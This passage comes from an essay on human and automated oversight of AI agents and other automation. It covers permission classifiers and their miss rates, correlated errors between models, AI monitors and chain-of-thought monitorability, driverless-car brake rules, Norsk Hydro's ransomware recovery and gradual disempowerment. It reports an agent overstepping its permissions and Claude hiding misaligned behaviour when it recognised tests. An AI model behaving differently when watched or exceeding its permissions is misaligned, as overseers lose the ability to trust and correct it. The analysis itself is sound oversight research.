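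Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users may already have been more productive, so the second figure is weak evidence of a benefit to customers, but it shows that Anthropic is selling higher productivity. The company did publish the classifier's 17% miss rate, even though it reflects poorly on the product.

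Outside firms hired by Anthropic also tested the system adversarially, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to some of their findings. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe. But Willison (2026) pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

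Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is sensible, but it depends on the user noticing that a task has become high-stakes. An agent can start on a harmless bug and reach a production database several steps later, and in auto mode nobody may be watching.

### Fewer decisions, in better places

Coding agents could ask people to approve fewer, more important actions, as a middle option between approving everything by hand and leaving it all to a classifier. Asking less often would not be enough, because the testers missed so much at the start of their sessions. It also has to be easier for people to judge each action well.

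One way to remove routine prompts is a *sandbox*, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. InfoQ (2026) describes Claude Code's version, which lets the agent change files in its own workspace but blocks network access by default. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84%. Like an interlock, a sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. However, somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and many useful tasks need network access.

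People could then concentrate on irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its programming interface appeared irreversible. If agents asked for approval only for those, people would get one request for every 125 actions. Claude made the estimates, often without seeing the wider system the agent was acting on, so the rule would miss some harmful actions. But a person who gets one request instead of 125 has time to find out what the command would do.

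Some customers Vorwerck interviewed had worked out a similar rule. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they probably aren't typical. Still, many developers seem to want similar safeguards. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

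People can also supervise by interrupting. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have been watching closely, or they may have had to correct mistakes later because they no longer approved each step. A person can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

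Users already reject many plans, so approving a plan at the start may be the most natural place for human judgement, but people can defer to an agent on large questions too. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an October 2026 trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a dataset with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At each of several decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the analytical choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

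Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't wrong to follow the agent, and the trial doesn't show how often they would have accepted a bad recommendation. Still, it is a reason not to count plan approval as an independent check until someone has measured how often reviewers catch bad plans. Companies could measure this by occasionally planting a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

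## What differs when the automation is a widely deployed AI model

Only eleven Therac-25 machines went into use, so a fault in their software could reach only a few clinics. Developers all over the world rely on Claude Code's agent and the classifier that checks it, both of which are Claude models. Suppliers also replace AI models often, and the automated checks on them are new. An organisation that has relied on AI models for years may be unable to go back to working without them.

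### A record for one version and one use

By the rule of three, 300,000 decisions without a failure support an error rate below 1 in 100,000. A hospital that used an AI model for 1,000 decisions a day would need 300 days to collect that many. If the supplier replaced the model every six months, the count would restart with each version, and even a version with no failures would support a limit of only about 1 in 60,000.

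Updates can make a model worse without its developer noticing. In April 2025, a ChatGPT update caused the chatbot to flatter people extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for examining models, points out that the problem became apparent only when users reported it, even though OpenAI had tested the update before release.

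Tests can also mislead because the model recognises them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it could tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about unrepresentative tests concerned programs that could not tell a test from real use.

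A model's use can change even when the model stays the same. A model that drafts letters to customers may start issuing refunds once someone connects it to the payment system. AECL made a similar change when it reused software routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, which lacked the earlier machine's hardware interlocks.

But wide use produces evidence quickly. If 1,000 such hospitals ran the same version and pooled their results, they would reach 300,000 decisions in about seven hours. Suppliers can also go back to an old version, as OpenAI did within days of the flattery problem. Restarting the count from zero is too strict if the supplier can show that little has changed.

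Reverting to an old model works well for errors that people notice at once, but poorly for something like a missed cancer, which can take two years to surface. By then the hospital may be several versions further on. Reverting also doesn't bring back reviewers who have left.

### Copies that fail together

Because those 1,000 hospitals all run the same model, they can pool their evidence, but they can also all lose the model on the same day. Suppose the model is unusable at each hospital on 1 day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital is affected on a typical day, and a relief team big enough for five hospitals would be too small less than once in four years. If a faulty update causes all the failures, every hospital needs the team on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a supplier could truthfully quote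 it in either.

Using models from different companies should help, but their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

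Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The answer keys for exam-style tests like these also contain some mistakes, and two good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. These mistakes could explain part of the greater overlap among accurate models, though probably not all of it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured something closer to a practical judgement. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each gave probabilities for 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. If three forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance:

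(1 + 2*r*)/3

Averaging three independent forecasts would cut the variance by two-thirds. At a correlation of 0.77, the cut is only about 15%. The correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 the cut is about half. The comparison is rough because the human figures came from earlier research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

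Newer models still share failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and no voting system can produce a right answer when every model is wrong. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 40% as many of these shared failures, so testing models in pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is. Because the best models are now so good at mathematics, a few of the 17 may be errors in the answer key or the marking.

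### One model checking another

If two models each fail on a share *p* of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share on which both fail is

*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose one model does a task, another checks it, and each fails 1% of the time:

| Correlation between failures | Both fail, per million cases | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 11 times |
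| 0.3 | 3,070 | 31 times |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 51 times |

Even a correlation of 0.1, usually considered weak, makes undetected errors eleven times as common. The correlations measured for forecasts can't be used directly in this formula, so a company would have to measure ρ on its own task.

Kim and colleagues saw the effect when they used one model to mark others' answers. Markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a marker accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models favour others like themselves, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

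*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining different models made failures less correlated but improved reliability less than half as much as independent failures would predict. The gain depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on how they prompted them. Companies train on overlapping text and sometimes build on the same base models, so a different brand name is weak evidence that two models fail independently. The paper recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again after every update.

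Defenders of AI checking can reply that an AI check may still catch more than the human check it replaces, even if it tends to make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than people did. But Anthropic wrote those commands itself, so the experiment could not reveal those shared mistakes. The classifier's 17% miss rate on cases where a real agent had overstepped is better evidence about them, and it is still far lower than the testers' miss rate.

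Checks that work differently from a panel of models, such as running the code or limiting what the agent's account can do, provide more independence. None of this helps when the instructions are wrong, because every model in the panel then works from the same bad instructions. Leveson considered wrong instructions the usual cause of software accidents.

### Monitors that depend on the model

The automated checks that might replace people are also less mature than the models they monitor. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't understand well.

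The simplest way to monitor a model is to read what it writes, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's researchers worry that this method will catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

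The alternative is to monitor the model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs such monitors on its products, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An organisation that removed human review because it had such a monitor would be relying on it for more than its developers say it can yet do.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the more promising tools. One component translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry real information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported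 the findings with other methods.

However, both components start as copies of the model they explain, so they might share some of its blind spots. Their training also does not directly reward true explanations. These are reasons to use the tool alongside other evidence, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions. It also finds that the best current models can generally be monitored, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. However, a monitor's catch rate can fall when the supplier releases a new model, even if nobody has changed the monitor, whereas improving the Therac-20's software did not weaken its protective circuits.

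### Cars without a brake pedal

Putting back a physical control that designers have left out is much harder than withdrawing a bad monitor, which a company can do in an afternoon. On 26 June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only a computer can drive. The braking standard dates from 1995 and assumes a human driver. The proposal would also remove the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated parking brake control in these cars, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Cars that keep manual controls would still need both.

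The case for removing the brake pedal is partly about safety. In a car with no driver, the pedal is within reach of a passenger who may be a child, drunk or stretching their legs. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving. A passenger looking at a phone is unlikely to notice a hazard in time, so passengers may catch very few of the automation's errors. This is a stronger argument than AECL had for leaving out interlocks, which no patient or operator could set off by mistake.

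NHTSA says the change would come "without detriment to vehicle safety", because the cars must still stop within the same distance. But stopping distance measures how well the brakes work once they are applied. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, quotes the agency acknowledging that the proposal does not cover whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation. NHTSA is developing separate tests for that.

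The agency also took no position on how passengers should tell the car to stop. AAMVA (2026), an association of officials who license drivers and enforce vehicle laws in the United States and Canada, asked it to settle this before any pedals are removed. The association also raised a concern about first responders, who have relied on manual controls to move and secure vehicles in emergencies. That use doesn't depend on an alert passenger, so the argument about accidental presses doesn't apply to it. A stop button for passengers and a protected control for first responders might keep most of the benefit without the pedal.

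Driverless cars have a growing track record. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo, the market leader, provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. But Waymo's cars are modified ordinary vehicles with steering wheels and pedals, so a person can still drive one that has broken down in a junction. Their record is therefore less informative about cars without manual controls.

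If the rule turned out to be a mistake, adding pedals to finished cars would rarely be practical. NHTSA could order a software fix or take the cars off the road, and people would have other ways to travel as long as there were few such cars. Exemptions currently keep the number low. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported that Amazon's Zoox is allowed to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years while it works to prove that they are safe. Once NHTSA has changed all the relevant standards, companies may no longer need exemptions, and that limit would disappear. Losing the limit may matter more than losing the pedal, because with few cars on the road, withdrawing them remains a realistic fallback.

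NHTSA extended the comment period to 26 August. The rule was still not final on 3 December, although the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the final versions of its new rules would come soon, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). Tesla did not wait for the rule before certifying its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and in September NHTSA began asking why it had done so without seeking an exemption. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, and no outcome has emerged. Tesla has since started carrying passengers in Dallas and plans to start in Miami on 10 December.

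### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

A company that still has the people and equipment for manual work can survive the sudden loss of its computers. In March 2019, criminals used ransomware to encrypt files at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, and demanded payment for the key. The company refused to pay. While it rebuilt its systems from backups, staff worked with pen and paper and ran many plants by hand.

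Hydro's public updates that month show this worked much better in some places than others. The smelters kept producing at close to normal rates with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shaped parts fell to about half its capacity in the first days. A week after the attack, its unit making parts for windows and façades was still almost at a standstill. The attack cost the company hundreds of millions of kroner.

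The difference probably had a lot to do with records. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so experienced staff can run it without looking much up. A plant that makes parts to order needs each customer's specification, and skill is little use if that is in an encrypted file. The backups mattered for the same reason.

Staff and skill also mattered. The machinery mostly still worked, and enough people understood it to run it without the usual systems. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help run some lines the old way. Their help was lucky rather than planned, and like the old navigators the US Navy could once have called on, they will not always be available.

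An office that loses its AI model may be worse off than Hydro's smelters were. Hydro lost the computers that supported its work, but a firm that uses a model to write its code or assess its insurance claims would also lose the system that does the work. If the firm had stopped hiring juniors ten years earlier, it would have few experienced people to call back. It could test how well it would cope by working without the model for three days and recording what stops.

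### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the same loss of capacity could happen to a whole society and end in catastrophe. Their argument does not require an AI system to rebel or seize power. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
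2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Competition pushes institutions to adopt it, because those that hold back lose out to those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey lose their force. Votes may remain but have less influence on what happens.
4. The changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' work.
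5. Eventually people cannot change course even if most of them want to, and they may lose access to the resources they need to live.

On this account, relying on people's participation is a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. Rulers who need soldiers have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd, even though nobody recruits soldiers for that purpose. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger of losing this safeguard to the situation in states that can neglect their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

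The most serious objection to the argument is that if AI systems reliably served their users, people could ask them to watch for this drift, explain it and help resist it. Owners and voters would still have the legal right to give the orders. Kulveit and colleagues answer that systems which each serve their own company or government faithfully can still produce a result that nobody wants, as competitors often do. That is possible, but there would have to be a reason why people with excellent advice would keep failing to coordinate.

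Critics can also point out that institutions don't look after people only because they need them. Many countries support pensioners who will never work again, and Norway has stayed democratic despite having a great deal of oil. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so its example suggests that strong institutions can resist the pressure, not that the pressure is absent. A small group who own the AI systems might also keep control while everyone else lost it, which would be a disaster too but would have different remedies.

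The early steps of the argument have some support. Skills fade, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review thinned as the volume of code grew. The last step has much less support. The FDA, the High Court in London and Washington's rail regulator were all able to force a correction from outside, and none depended on the system it was correcting. The argument becomes more worrying if regulators and courts come to rely on the same few models as the organisations they oversee. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely the final outcome is, or how long it would take.

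### The EU's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

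The organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These requirements are sensible, and the mention of automation bias shows that the drafters knew how oversight fails. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure the overseer's catch rate, and it sets no minimum for it. A company could meet much of Article 14 with a well-designed screen, a trained employee and a stop button, and still have an overseer who approves nearly everything. The Act also does not require a company to keep enough staff to do the work without AI, as Hydro's smelters could.

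The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The delay gives companies and standards bodies another 12 to 16 months to work out what effective oversight means in practice. Companies can also reorganise their work around AI in that time, and some of the people who could have overseen it may have left before the duty applies.
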